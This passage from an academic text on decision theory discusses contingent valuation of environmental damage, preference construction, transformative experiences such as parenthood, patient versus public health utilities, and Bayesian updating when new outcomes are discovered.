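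A utility function could, in principle, produce these results. Perhaps people want somebody to do something about the ponds and don't much mind how many birds it saves. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch found that people in Toronto would pay almost as much to maintain fishing in the lakes of one small part of Ontario as in all of Ontario's lakes (described in Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1992, *Valuing Environmental Resources*). They concluded that people were buying moral satisfaction, which is much the same for a small good cause as for a large one. If they are right, the answers measure how people feel about contributing, but a court that wants to charge a polluter for dead birds needs to know how much people mind the deaths.

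The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which was writing the federal rules for oil-spill claims, asked a panel of social scientists whether such surveys could be trusted. In *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) concluded that the surveys could give useful information about passive-use losses if they met strict guidelines. The panel said researchers should interview a random sample in person, get a high response rate, and ask people to vote for or against a programme at a stated price. They should describe the programme accurately, pretest the questionnaire thoroughly, and prefer design choices that lower the estimate. They should also check that respondents understood and accepted the scenario, and ask them why they voted as they did. The Alaska survey had already followed most of these guidelines.

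The panel also required a scope test, partly because of the bird experiment. Researchers had to describe different amounts of damage to separate groups and show that the answers changed accordingly. The Alaska survey had described the same spill to everyone, so it included no such test.

### Choosing one and paying more for the other

Survey answers may depend on the form of the question even when the survey passes a scope test. In the early 1970s the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic studied this with simple bets. Suppose bet A gives a 90% chance of $10 and bet B a 10% chance of $80. People often choose the safer bet when they can have only one, yet put a higher price on the riskier bet when they value each separately. Say someone chooses A, but thinks A is worth exactly $8 and B exactly $12. They are indifferent between B and $12, prefer $12 to $8, and are indifferent between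 $8 and A, so by transitivity they prefer B to A, but they chose A. No utility function can represent this pattern, which is called a preference reversal. A utility function can represent insensitivity to scope, though it would be an odd one, nearly flat in the number of birds.

Preference reversals also affect environmental values. Gregory and colleagues report that Irwin and others compared cleaner air with consumer goods such as a better camera. People offered to pay more for the camera but chose cleaner air when they had to pick between the two. Irwin and others had predicted this from two known effects. People asked for a dollar amount focus on things they already think of in dollars, such as a camera. When choosing, they favour the option that is better on the more important attribute. A regulator would therefore get opposite answers about which improvement the public preferred, depending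 on whether people were asked to name a price or to choose.

Theories of rational choice assume procedure invariance, meaning that equivalent ways of asking about the same options should produce the same ranking. In *The construction of preference*, Slovic (1995) argues from results like these that the assumption often fails because people often construct their preferences during elicitation. A person who has no ready answer builds one from details of the question, such as its wording, its units and any figures it mentions. Because the two questions shift answers in predictable directions, a larger sample wouldn't remove the conflict.

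The claim that preferences are "often" constructed allows that people already have some preferences. Gregory and colleagues order goods by how much experience people have of buying them, from groceries through appliances, cars and houses to clean air and wilderness. They argue that people may care intensely about a wilderness without having any sum of money in mind for it.

A 1979 experiment shows how wide that gap can be. Slovic, Lichtenstein and the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people how serious a death from each of 34 causes was for society, compared with a standard loss of money. The standard was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another. On average, the first group rated a death caused by alcohol at 0.91 times its standard, or $910,000, and the second group rated it at 0.89 times, or $8,900. Across the 34 causes, the two groups' ratings had a correlation of 0.94. People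 had fairly definite views about which deaths were worse, but the dollar amounts depended almost entirely on the standard they were given.

### Building the value on purpose

Gregory and colleagues accept that courts and agencies need a monetary figure. They argue that if people are going to construct a value anyway, the analyst should help them do it well. They compare the analyst to an architect building something sound rather than an archaeologist uncovering what is already there. Their method uses multiattribute utility theory, which was also used to divide the outcomes of prenatal testing into parts. They illustrate it with a pollutant in Lake Michigan.

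The analyst first works out what the damage consists of. Experts describe the lake before and after the spill. The analyst then meets three to ten groups of three to seven people with different interests, such as environmentalists and chamber of commerce members, and asks what matters to them about the damage. Dead fish may mean an ugly beach, lost genetic diversity and lost fishing jobs. The groups arrange these concerns into a tree, from general ones such as scenic beauty to countable ones such as dead fish per acre of beach. The aim is a single tree that all the groups accept as complete. To add the parts up later, the analyst also has to check that the value of one part doesn't depend on the level of another.

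Next, the groups score each measure from 0 to 100 over a fixed range of outcomes, then weigh the ranges against each other. The analyst keeps checking that their answers are consistent. If someone considers the full change in beauty twice as bad as the full change in fishing, and the change in fishing four times as bad as the change in tourism, they should consider the change in beauty eight times as bad as the change in tourism. If they say five times, the analyst asks them to think again. The analyst can't tell from the inconsistency alone which of the three answers is wrong.

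The third step is to add up the weighted scores and convert the total into dollars. The analyst needs at least one part of the damage whose cost is known, such as a fishery's loss from a ton of dead fish. Suppose the whole damage comes to 60 units, lost fishing makes up 5 of them, and the fishery lost $2 million. Each unit is then worth $400,000, and the whole damage is $24 million. If the groups had given fishing 4 units and left the total at 60, the whole damage would be $30 million, and with 6 units it would be $20 million. Because a small change in one judgement can change the result by millions of dollars, Gregory and colleagues recommend making the conversion at several points.

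Finally, the analyst varies the weights to see which affect the result most, and takes those back to the groups. Different groups will probably arrive at different totals. Gregory and colleagues cite encouraging evidence that the method reduces disagreement between polarised groups, but say researchers still need to find out when it can produce one figure that everybody accepts.

The Lake Michigan method also removes the question of who should pay, because people only have to judge how bad the damage is. In an air-quality study that Gregory and colleagues cite, 35% of respondents refused to name a payment or said zero, although their other answers showed that they valued the improvement highly. The same objection affected the Alaska survey, where 18% of respondents protested, without prompting, that Exxon or the oil companies should bear the cost. Carson and colleagues estimate that the median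 would have been $37 instead of $30 without these protests. However, the Lake Michigan method uses a much smaller sample, of fewer than 100 people chosen for their range of views, so the result does not describe what the population as a whole would pay.

### The defence of the surveys

Carson and colleagues reply that people in a well-designed survey do respond to what they are buying. In the Alaska survey, people were willing to pay more if they expected a future spill to do more damage than the *Exxon Valdez*, and less if they expected less damage or doubted that escort ships would work. This is weaker evidence than a scope test because the respondents formed these expectations themselves. Someone who loves the Alaskan coast may both expect more damage and offer more money. Carson and colleagues call the evidence on expected damage "suggestive", and also point to other surveys in which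 the answers varied with what the interviewers described.

The answers were stable too. Surveys in two Ohio cities gave statistically indistinguishable results at three points over a year, and when another organisation repeated the national survey two years later, the results were almost identical. People were therefore probably not answering at random, but they may not have had a value in mind beforehand, because the same 20 minutes of explanation could lead similar people to construct the same value each time.

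Kevin Boyle, one of the economists behind the bird experiment, partly defended the surveys in a 2010 foreword to the second edition of the study. Each shopper had seen only one number of birds. In a shop, people can compare a small packet with a large one, and Boyle thought it was a lot to expect consistent answers from people who never see the alternatives. Many economists have since turned to choice experiments, which show each person several levels of damage at different prices. In one comparison these were more sensitive to scope than contingent valuation, but there is also evidence that they overstate what people would pay by more. Boyle cites a review of 28 studies that compared hypothetical payments with real ones, in which the median overstatement was 35%. That comparison is impossible for the Sound as a whole, because no one can buy an unspoiled Sound. When Boyle wrote, oil from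 the *Deepwater Horizon* was spreading in the Gulf of Mexico, and he expected similar surveys to be important in assessing that damage too.

Economists also disagree about how sensitive to scope the answers should be. A scope test only requires the answers to rise as the scope increases. The stricter adding-up test requires that what people would pay for a whole programme equal what they would pay for one part plus what they would pay for the rest once they have that part. Desvousges and two colleagues used such a test in 2015, and Whitehead (2024), an economist who had criticised their paper, was still disputing it with them. He conceded one mistake in his criticism but said that correcting it left his conclusions unchanged.

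Another, practical argument for the surveys is that leaving out passive-use losses amounts to pricing them at zero, which is surely too low. An article in the magazine Choices (1993) argued that there were principled reasons to count these losses, and that contingent valuation would have to perform very badly before measurement problems outweighed those reasons. These arguments support having a figure, but they don't help a court decide between $2.8 billion and $7.19 billion.

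### Whether the help uncovers a value or supplies one

Gregory and colleagues expect people to arrive at better values by working through trade-offs, and there is some evidence that this makes preferences more stable. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, paid 84 students to listen to unpleasant noises, chosen because nobody would already have preferences about them. The noises varied in loudness, length and the points they earned, which determined most of the students' pay. Some students only read descriptions of the noises, and others also heard them. Two further groups chose between pairs of noises, one facing easy choices and the other facing real trade-offs. Preferences stabilised fastest in the students who had faced the trade-offs.

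Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that people construct preferences when a subject is new to them and develop stable ones with experience. However, the students in their study heard each noise after choosing it, so they could learn whether they had chosen well. A group that weighs dead fish against fishing jobs gets no such feedback. Its members may become more consistent only because they remember the answer they settled on.

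The analyst's choices can also influence that answer. Gregory and colleagues cite evidence that people give a minor attribute more weight if it is the only one described clearly for every option. A tree with a precise count of dead fish and a vague entry for genetic diversity might therefore lead people to give the fish too much weight. To check for this, two analysts could draw up different but equally reasonable trees and use them with similar groups. If the totals agreed, that would suggest the groups already had something like that value. If they didn't, at least part of the value would have come from the trees.

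The 1979 experiment on causes of death suggests that structured questions may well uncover what people already think about which losses are worse, and roughly by how much, since respondents ranked the causes in much the same way whichever standard they had. But the dollar figure in the Alaska survey depended on a scenario and a set of prices that the researchers had chosen, and for Lake Michigan it would depend on which known cost the analyst used to convert units into money. The parties to a lawsuit could still agree on such a procedure in advance and accept the figure it produced, even though no household had that amount in mind before the interview.

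## Life-changing experiences: judging an outcome before living it

The Alaska interviewers could explain to each household what an oil spill does to a coast. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that no explanation is enough for some outcomes, because people can learn how good or bad these outcomes are only by living through them. Her main example is having a child. Many people try to decide whether to have one by imagining their lives with and without a child. Paul calls an experience transformative if it changes what someone cares about and also teaches them what something is like, which they could not have learned any other way.

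### Unknown value and changed values

Consider a woman who could have a child, can afford one and has a willing partner, so that she only has to decide whether she wants to. Paul's argument about her has four premises:

- *Rational choice.* To choose by expected utility, she needs at least a rough value for each of the most important outcomes.
- *Subjective value.* An important part of an outcome's value is what it would be like for her to live it.
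- *Knowledge.* She can know what it is like to be a parent only by becoming one.
- *Value.* She can estimate how good this would be for her only if she knows what it is like.

So she can't rationally choose to have a child based on what she thinks it would be like. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) draws the same conclusion about choosing to remain childless on that basis. The woman also can't decide using only what she already knows, such as the cost of childcare. Villiger (2024) explains in *Transformative Experience* that Paul thinks the unknown part may be good or bad enough to outweigh everything else. But Paul's argument doesn't apply to people who base the decision on something else. Paul and Healy (2013), in *What you Can't Expect when you're Expecting*, accept that someone could rationally stay childless solely because they think there are too many people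 already.

The knowledge premise is easier to accept for cochlear implants, which Paul also discusses in the book, than for parenthood. These surgically fitted devices give some deaf people a sense of hearing. A future parent may have helped to raise a younger brother, but someone who has always been deaf seems to have had no experience that resembles hearing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* points out. *'Transforming' self and world* (Finlay and Molano-Fisher, 2008) describes how Patricia Molano-Fisher received an implant after 50 years of profound deafness. The world was now alien to her and full of noise, and she found this a mixed blessing. Other people felt different to her, and she struggled with her changed relationship to herself.

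Before the operation, she couldn't tell how good life with the implant would be. The implant also changed her sense of who she was, so she might judge the result by different values from those she had when she chose it.

Either problem can occur without the other. Someone who has never eaten Vegemite doesn't know how much they would enjoy it, but trying it won't change what they care about in life. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit a fortune. He comes from an aristocratic family, so he presumably has a fair idea of what wealth is like. He fears that it will make him lose his ideals, and tells his wife to think of him as having ceased to exist if it does. More information wouldn't solve his problem, although it would help the person who has never eaten Vegemite.

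### What a person can know in advance

Many philosophers think people can learn more about parenthood beforehand than Paul allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several of their suggestions, including that graduate students already know what it is like to be short of sleep and money, and that someone with a good imagination might extrapolate from an evening's babysitting to life as a parent. Paul replies that if earlier experience has taught someone what parenthood is like, becoming a parent is not transformative for them. This reply saves the knowledge premise only by making it true by definition, and it leaves open how many would-be parents the argument applies to. Villiger cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, which found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. This finding challenges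 Paul's view, although people may be predicting both badly.

Other critics reject the premise about subjective value. Bykvist and Stefánsson argue that a person can often decide on other grounds unless they are a "texture fetishist", someone who cares mainly about how an outcome feels. This seems right for many choices, but plenty of people decide whether to have children partly by asking what being a parent would feel like.

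Another objection is that decision theory may not need people to look up their utilities. Pettigrew agrees in *Transformative experience and decision theory* that Paul's argument does not affect versions of the theory, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, in which utilities only summarise existing preferences. But the woman is still trying to form the preferences that those utilities would summarise.

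The value premise has a fairly clear counterexample. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box that everyone enjoys looking into, but nobody can describe the experience. A person can rationally decide to look, because they know the experience is good without knowing what it is like. Parents' reports are more mixed, so the woman needs a way to combine them.

### Averaging over an unknown utility

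Pettigrew proposes treating her own utility as one more fact about the world that she is unsure of, like the condition of Savage's sixth egg. She lists the utility functions she might turn out to have, gives each a probability, and averages:

$$EU(\text{child}) = p_1 u_1(\text{child}) + \ldots + p_n u_n(\text{child})$$

The prenatal-testing algorithm did the same with its prior over a new patient's utility functions. The patient could then answer questions, but if Paul is right, the would-be parent's answers about parenthood would be guesses.

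Pettigrew imagines a large survey of people like her, in which 70% of respondents give being a parent a high utility and 30% a low one. Suppose that on her scale life without a child is worth 0.5, and parenthood is worth 0.9 if she turns out to be in the larger group and 0.2 if she doesn't. Then

$$EU(\text{child}) = 0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.69$$

This clearly favours having a child. Staying childless would be the better choice only if the chance of her being in the larger group were below about 43%.

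Paul and Healy consider a rule that needs no probabilities, which is to choose the option with the best worst case. The worst case with a child is 0.2, so this rule tells her to stay childless. They object that it would give the same advice to a woman who believes she would love to have a baby. (Minimax regret, another rule without probabilities, recommends the child here. She could lose at most 0.3 by having one and 0.4 by not having one.)

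Pettigrew's percentages are invented. Paul and Healy report that parents with children at home are, on average, less happy than people without children, and that people whose children have left home are about as satisfied as people who never had any. They conclude that the odds favour staying childless, but that a particular woman may still find parenthood fulfilling. This is true, but any good bet can turn out badly, so it isn't a reason to reject averaging.

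A more serious problem is that she may not know which people to compare herself with. The philosopher Sarah Moss gives the example of a survey in which 50% of women call childbirth miraculous, but only 10% of those who declined an epidural do. A woman who doesn't know whether she will have an epidural can't simply assume that her chance is 50%. Pettigrew similarly accepts that she should abandon the 70% if the parents in his survey had drastically different utilities from hers in the rest of life.

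The parents' utilities may also correspond to different values on her scale. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, points out that she can't use other people's utilities until she can match at least two points on their scale to two points on hers, and he doubts that such points exist. If what the parents call a high utility is only 0.6 on her scale, the average drops to 0.48, and staying childless becomes the better choice on the same survey data.

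Parents' testimony may also be unreliable. Paul and Healy note that a mother who says she is happier with her child may be unable to imagine life without the child. Paul's *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019) makes a similar point with an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted recommend it warmly, but becoming vampires may have changed what they want.

Even accurate reports wouldn't fully satisfy Paul, because she thinks people should make such choices authentically, from their own point of view. Pettigrew replies that the woman consults other parents to find out about herself, so she would ignore them if she learned they were nothing like her, whereas someone who was just following the majority wouldn't care. According to Villiger, Paul now accepts that testimony can sometimes make such a choice rational, though the person gives up authenticity. If so, she and Pettigrew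 largely agree that averaging can be rational, and disagree mainly about whether a rational choice is good enough.

AI might make the predictions more personal. Earp and colleagues proposed a "personalized patient preference predictor", which would use a patient's emails and social media posts, along with data on other people, to help predict what an incapacitated patient would choose. Villiger considers using it to advise would-be parents. The predictor could count how many baby videos the woman watches, but it could only use that count to predict how she would value parenthood by generalising from other people who watch them. He concludes that the predicted values would still not be her own. Other people's choices would be no better as data, since they didn't know how good parenthood would be when they chose it. By Pettigrew's standard, however, a prediction from a more closely matched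 group would still improve on the survey if it was accurate and on her scale.

### Choosing for the sake of discovery

Paul proposes that the woman ask whether she wants to discover what being a parent is like and who she would become, whether or not the experience is pleasant. If she does, she can rationally have a child, and if she would rather not find out, she can rationally decline. She can answer this question without predicting how much she would enjoy parenthood.

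Villiger reports that few philosophers have accepted this proposal. Paul argued that the unknown subjective value of parenthood may outweigh anything the woman already knows, and it is unclear why it couldn't also outweigh the value of discovery. If discovery is valuable because of how it feels, she can't know its value in advance either. The proposal also helps her little if she must choose between two transformative options, such as having a child and emigrating alone, since she would discover something either way. A wish to discover may still be a good reason to try something new, but it seems she would still have to weigh it along with her other considerations.

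### Present values against future values

The average of 0.69 didn't account for changed values, because it used only the utility that the woman would assign to parenthood once she was a parent. Suppose she knows that a child would mean fewer evenings with friends and more with family. By her current values, that life is worth only 0.3. Life without a child is worth 0.5 to her both now and later, because her values wouldn't change if she didn't have one.

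Pettigrew suggests a weighted sum of the utilities she has at different times. With a weight of $w$ on her later values and the rest on her present ones,

$$U(\text{child}) = (1 - w) \times 0.3 + w \times 0.69$$

| Weight on later values | Having a child | Staying childless | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.40 | 0.50 | staying childless |
| 50% | 0.495 | 0.50 | staying childless, just |
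| 75% | 0.59 | 0.50 | having a child |

The better choice changes at about 51%. Her beliefs about parenthood are the same in every row, so a better survey wouldn't help her decide which row to use.

Pettigrew considers giving less weight to later values the more they differ from present ones. This fits the case of a left-wing voter who may become right-wing with age and sees no reason to vote for that future self's party now. But it also means that a woman might decide against having a child simply because becoming a parent would change her values, and Pettigrew thinks something has gone wrong if she does. Asking her which values she would like to have doesn't settle the matter, because she is glad to put friends first now and would probably be glad to put family first as a parent.

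Paul objects that the weighted sum treats the woman's future self like another person whose interests she has to balance against her own. The sum also assumes that 0.3 now and 0.69 later are on the same scale, which raises the same problem as the earlier comparison between her and other parents. Pettigrew proposes a way to match the scales, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes whether any such comparison succeeds as an open question. Villiger adds that AI could not supply the weights even if it correctly predicted every change in the woman's values, because how much each set of values should count is a moral or practical question rather than a prediction.

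Sometimes other people have to choose the weights. A man may sign an advance directive refusing treatment if he develops severe dementia, and later seem content with his life. If he then needs treatment, his doctor has to choose between following the directive, which gives priority to the values he had when he signed it, and treating him, which gives priority to the values he seems to have now. Villiger cites an argument that such a directive may have little moral force, because the man signed it without knowing what dementia would be like or how it might change his preferences.

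### People who live with a condition and people who imagine it

Health researchers have measured how far the valuations of patients and other people differ. Boyd, Sutherland and colleagues (1990), in *Whose Utilities for Decision Analysis?*, studied colostomy, an operation that leads the bowel out through an opening in the abdomen. They asked five groups to value a description of life with a colostomy: rectal cancer patients who had one, patients treated with radiotherapy who didn't, doctors who treated the disease, and two groups of healthy people. *Decision-making strategies*, a review of research on health decisions, gives the values as 0.92 for patients with a colostomy and 0.80 for patients without one, on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (perfect health). In a standard gamble, a value of 0.80 would mean accepting up to a 20% risk of death to be rid of the colostomy, compared with 8% for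 a value of 0.92.

*Decision-making strategies* also reports a gap for kidney dialysis, citing a study by Sackett and Torrance. *Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn’s disease* compares about 200 patients with 221 members of the public, who valued descriptions of this bowel disease by time trade-off.

| Condition | Patients | People without the condition |
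|---|---|---|
| Colostomy | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Dialysis | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Severe Crohn's disease | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Severe Crohn's disease with active fistulas | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Mild Crohn's disease | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Mild Crohn's disease with active fistulas | 0.80 | 0.80 |

These gaps don't prove that people have to live with a condition to judge it. Nobody assigned the patients to their conditions at random, and some of those who had a colostomy may have minded the prospect less to begin with. Healthy people also give values closer to those of patients after researchers prompt them to think about how they might adapt, so at least part of the gap comes from something they can correct without having the illness.

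In *Misremembering colostomies?*, Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) surveyed 195 patients by mail, 95 with a colostomy and 100 whose colostomy had been reversed, and recruited 567 other people over the internet. All three groups valued life with a colostomy by time trade-off. The former patients gave it much lower utilities than the current patients did, even though they had lived with one. *Systematic review of health state utility values for economic evaluation*, which covers colorectal cancer, reports a difference of 0.20 between former and current patients, equivalent to two years of healthy life in a ten-year time trade-off.

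Lack of experience can't explain the former patients' answers. They may have forgotten how well they coped, as the study's title suggests, or they may have gone back to judging a colostomy by the standards of someone without one. They may also have adapted less than current patients because their colostomies were temporary. Whatever the reason, a person deciding about the operation would hear different testimony from current and former patients.

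The direction of the gap also depends on the condition. In *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005) found that pain patients gave pain lower utilities than other people did. The researchers had expected this because pain has no clear outward sign and others may underestimate it.

Some of the gap between patients' and the public's ratings may come from how health is measured. Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues (2006), in *It must be awful for them*, point out that people have to interpret the rating scale as well as the illness, and patients may interpret the scale differently from the public. Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011), in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, think that measurement methods probably account for most of the difference. *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer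 Utility Values for Dementia* cites a meta-analysis in which patients and the public gave almost identical values to hypothetical conditions, but patients gave higher values when they rated their own health and the public rated a description of it.

### Whose valuations should set health policy

Health services use these utilities to decide which treatments to fund. They multiply years of life by utility to get quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, and compare treatments by cost per QALY. Suppose an operation costs $40,000 and gives someone with a colostomy ten years in full health instead of ten years with the colostomy. If life with a colostomy has a utility of 0.80, the gain is 2 QALYs, at $20,000 per QALY. At 0.92, it is 0.8 QALYs, at $50,000 per QALY. A health service that pays up to $30,000 per QALY would fund the operation at the first utility but not at the second.

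Patients' higher valuations can also help them. A drug that gives someone with a colostomy ten more years of life produces 9.2 QALYs by the patients' valuation and 8 by the lower one. In general, the higher valuation makes it look less worthwhile to cure a condition and more worthwhile to extend the lives of people who have it.

*Influence of response shift and disposition on patient-reported outcomes* reports that most national guidelines require valuations from the public, for reasons of democratic legitimacy. Patients describe their health, and the public's values are used to convert those descriptions into utilities. One objection is that patients know more about the condition. *Whom should we ask?*, a review of the arguments on both sides, reports several replies. Patients may overestimate their quality of life because they have adapted, or they may find it hard to admit how bad their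 condition is. Some philosophers compare them to a happy slave, whose contentment doesn't show that slavery is harmless.

The comparison is harsh, but it identifies a real difficulty. A patient may rate life with a colostomy highly because she has found that it interferes with very little, in which case the public is misinformed and could learn from her. Or she may have stopped caring about things she can no longer do. Her rating would then reflect changed values, and a health service would have to decide whether to count those activities as a loss to her. Asking people to explain their ratings and telling the public how patients adapt would help separate these cases. Until researchers have done that for a given condition, a health service could calculate the cost per QALY with both the patients' and the public's ratings, and look more closely at any treatment for which the two lead to different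 decisions.

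## Newly discovered outcomes: revising a decision when the list of possibilities grows

Sometimes nobody has thought of the outcome that turns out to matter most, whereas a healthy person who rates life with a colostomy at least knows that the operation exists. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a patient and her doctor list two outcomes of taking a drug: cure, with probability 0.6 and utility 1, and no cure, with probability 0.4 and utility 0. The drug's expected utility is 0.60. Without it she will stay ill, which has utility 0, so she decides to take it. Then another hospital reports that some people on the drug have permanently lost their sense of balance, which nobody had imagined a drug of this kind could cause.

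The patient can now value the new outcome with a standard gamble. Suppose she is indifferent between staying ill for certain and a gamble with an 8/9 chance of a cure and a 1/9 chance of losing her balance. The new outcome is then worth −8 on her scale, since 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × (−8) = 0. It is less obvious what she should do with her old probabilities.

### Why Bayes' rule does not apply

People usually revise probabilities by Bayes' rule. When they learn that $E$ is true, the probability of an outcome $A$ becomes

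$$P(A \mid E) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } E)}{P(E)}$$

Both probabilities on the right have to exist before the news arrives. The theory assumes they do because it starts from a complete list of what might be true, which *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes as a list of "known unknowns". But the patient never had a probability for "this drug can destroy a person's balance".

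Being unaware of a side effect is different from giving it a probability of zero. Someone who gives it zero probability is certain that the drug can't affect balance and would bet heavily on that, whereas the patient had no opinion either way. Schipper (2011) uses this difference to define unawareness in *Preference-Based Unawareness*. A person is unaware of an event if neither the event nor its negation matters to her choices, so that she ignores what an option would yield in either case. An experimenter would struggle to check this by offering her bets on the event, because the offer would make her aware of it.

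### Keeping the old proportions

In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for such discoveries, which they called reverse Bayesianism. Piermont (2021), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, states it as a condition on any two possibilities $E$ and $F$ that the person already knew about. If $\pi_0$ gives her probabilities before the discovery and $\pi_1$ her probabilities after it, then

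$$\frac{\pi_1(E)}{\pi_1(F)} = \frac{\pi_0(E)}{\pi_0(F)}$$

A cure was one and a half times as likely as no cure, and it has to stay that way. If the patient gives loss of balance a probability of 0.10, the two old outcomes share the other 0.90 in the same proportion as before, which makes 0.54 for a cure and 0.36 for no cure. The drug's expected utility is now

$$0.54 \times 1 + 0.36 \times 0 + 0.10 \times (-8) = -0.26$$

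and she should refuse it. The rule's name makes sense if one runs the example backwards. Suppose a test shows that this particular patient can't lose her balance. Bayes' rule then removes that outcome and divides the other two probabilities by 0.90, which brings back 0.6 and 0.4.

Reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine the 0.10 or the −8. The patient could follow it exactly and arrive at any of these expected utilities for the drug:

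| Probability of losing her balance | If its utility is −3 | If its utility is −8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| 5% | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| 10% | 0.24 | −0.26 |

With a utility of −8, the drug stops being worth taking at a probability of about 7%.

Karni and Vierø's rule also covers discoveries that divide an old outcome into finer ones. If doctors learn that some cures last for life and others for five years, the two kinds of cure together keep the old probability of 0.6, and the rule again does not determine how to divide it. The patient could treat the side effect this way too, by dividing both cure and no cure into cases with and without loss of balance. To get 0.54 for cure and 0.36 for no cure in the cases without loss of balance, she would have to assume that the side effect is equally common whether or not the drug works. Keeping the ratio fixed therefore depends on a medical assumption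 that may be false.

If the damage occurs only in people whom the drug would otherwise have cured, the whole 0.10 is subtracted from the probability of a cure, and the expected utility is −0.30. If it occurs only in people whom the drug would have failed, the expected utility is −0.20. She should refuse the drug either way. The probability of damage above which she should refuse varies only between 6.7% and 7.5%, so a wrong ratio would do her much less harm than a wrong probability or utility for the side effect.

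### When the discovery is itself evidence

A discovery can also change the old probabilities much more than this. Piermont imagines a card player who thinks his opponent is irrational because her moves make no sense under the rules. He then finds out that the game has two variants. He hasn't learned the rules of either, but it now seems much more likely that she is playing sensibly by rules he doesn't know. He had considered from the beginning that she might be rational or irrational, so reverse Bayesianism would have kept the ratio of their probabilities fixed.

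The patient could reason in the same way. Suppose several people dropped out of the drug's trial, and the researchers assumed that they had recovered and lost interest. The other hospital's report makes it more likely that they left because they felt unsteady. The 60% cure rate is then doubtful too, so she shouldn't just scale it down to 54%.

Discoveries and ordinary evidence often arrive together. In another of Piermont's examples, a patient assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 to three possible diseases, A, B and C. His doctor then tells him that C has two variants, C1 and C2, and that his tests rule out C2. Under Piermont's own rule, extended Bayesianism, the patient first divides C's probability between the variants, say 1/8 each. He then removes C2 and divides the remaining probabilities by 7/8, which gives 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C1. A is still twice as likely as B, because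 the news ruled out no part of either. But A is now four times as likely as C, up from twice as likely.

The patient chose the even split between C1 and C2. With other splits, the probability of A could end up anywhere between 1/2 and 2/3. Reverse Bayesianism is the special case of Piermont's rule in which the person becomes aware of something new but rules nothing out. Piermont therefore generalises Karni and Vierø's rule rather than rejecting it.

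Extended Bayesianism gives the least guidance about the most radical discoveries. If the news partly contradicts every possibility on the old list, it allows almost any new probabilities, as long as whatever was impossible before stays impossible. Piermont calls such news a paradigm shift and thinks the rule is right to impose so little. That is reasonable, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide soon.

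### Expecting something new

In the example so far, the patient heard about the side effect before taking the drug. Most patients are not warned, but they may know that earlier drugs had effects that nobody foresaw. Economists call this awareness of unawareness, and it lets people estimate how likely a surprise is even if they cannot describe it.

Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, examines rules for assigning a probability to kinds of outcome that nobody has seen yet. Probably the oldest comes from the mathematician Augustus De Morgan in 1838. His rule uses an urn that starts with one black ball. After each draw, the ball goes back with one more ball, which has the same colour if the drawn ball was coloured and a new colour if it was black. Each colour other than black stands for a kind of outcome that people have already seen, and black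 stands for a new kind. After $T$ draws, the chance that the next outcome is new is $1/(T+1)$.

Suppose that ten people have taken the drug and it has cured six of them. Under De Morgan's rule, the eleventh person has a 6/11 chance of a cure, a 4/11 chance of no cure, and a 1/11 chance, or about 9%, of something new. If she loses her balance, the chances for the twelfth person are 6/12 for a cure, 4/12 for no cure, 1/12 for loss of balance, and 1/12 for another new outcome. A cure is still one and a half times as likely as no cure, so the rule satisfies reverse Bayesianism, and it also specifies the probability of the newly discovered outcome, which reverse Bayesianism leaves undetermined.

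In a more general version, the chance of something new is

$$\frac{\alpha k + \theta}{T + \theta}$$

where $k$ is the number of different kinds of outcome so far. A higher $\theta$ means that the person expected more novelty at the start, and a higher $\alpha$ means that each past surprise makes her expect more of them. De Morgan's rule sets $\alpha$ to 0 and $\theta$ to 1. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.5 doubles the eleventh patient's chance of a surprise to 2/11, on exactly the same data. Schipper shows how to infer the two numbers from a person's choices, which reveals what she believes but not whether she is right. These rules also treat every draw as alike. If the first ten patients were all in their twenties and the eleventh is eighty, her chance of a surprise is probably higher than the formula suggests.

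### Valuing something one cannot describe

None of these rules assigns a utility to the surprise. *Partial Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2018) studies people who have a name for something without knowing all the properties that define it. For example, a computer buyer may have read that quantum computers factor large numbers faster than ordinary ones but never have heard of qubits, which are part of what defines a quantum computer.

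Halpern and Piermont compare three assumptions about how a buyer values computers. Under the loosest, she can prefer one machine because of a property she can't name, much as people buy a share because they suppose other investors have seen something in it. The second requires any difference in value to rest on a property or concept she is aware of, so she may still pay more for a machine because it is a quantum computer. The strictest counts only the properties she is aware of. If she knows that some property separates quantum computers from ordinary ones, but not which one, she gives that property no value.

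Halpern and Piermont present this last assumption as neutral towards unawareness, but their model doesn't depend on it. It seems a poor rule for the patient, because she would have to value an entirely new type of drug the same as an established one whenever she knew of no specific difference between them. The drug's newness is a good reason to expect surprises, and the second assumption would let her take that into account.

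People can also use concepts to protect themselves from things they haven't thought of. The buyer can't demand a property she has never heard of, but her contract can make the sale depend on the machine being a quantum computer. Similarly, insurance against "any lasting harm from the drug" would cover the patient for loss of balance even if neither she nor the insurer had considered it.

### A placeholder for the unforeseeable

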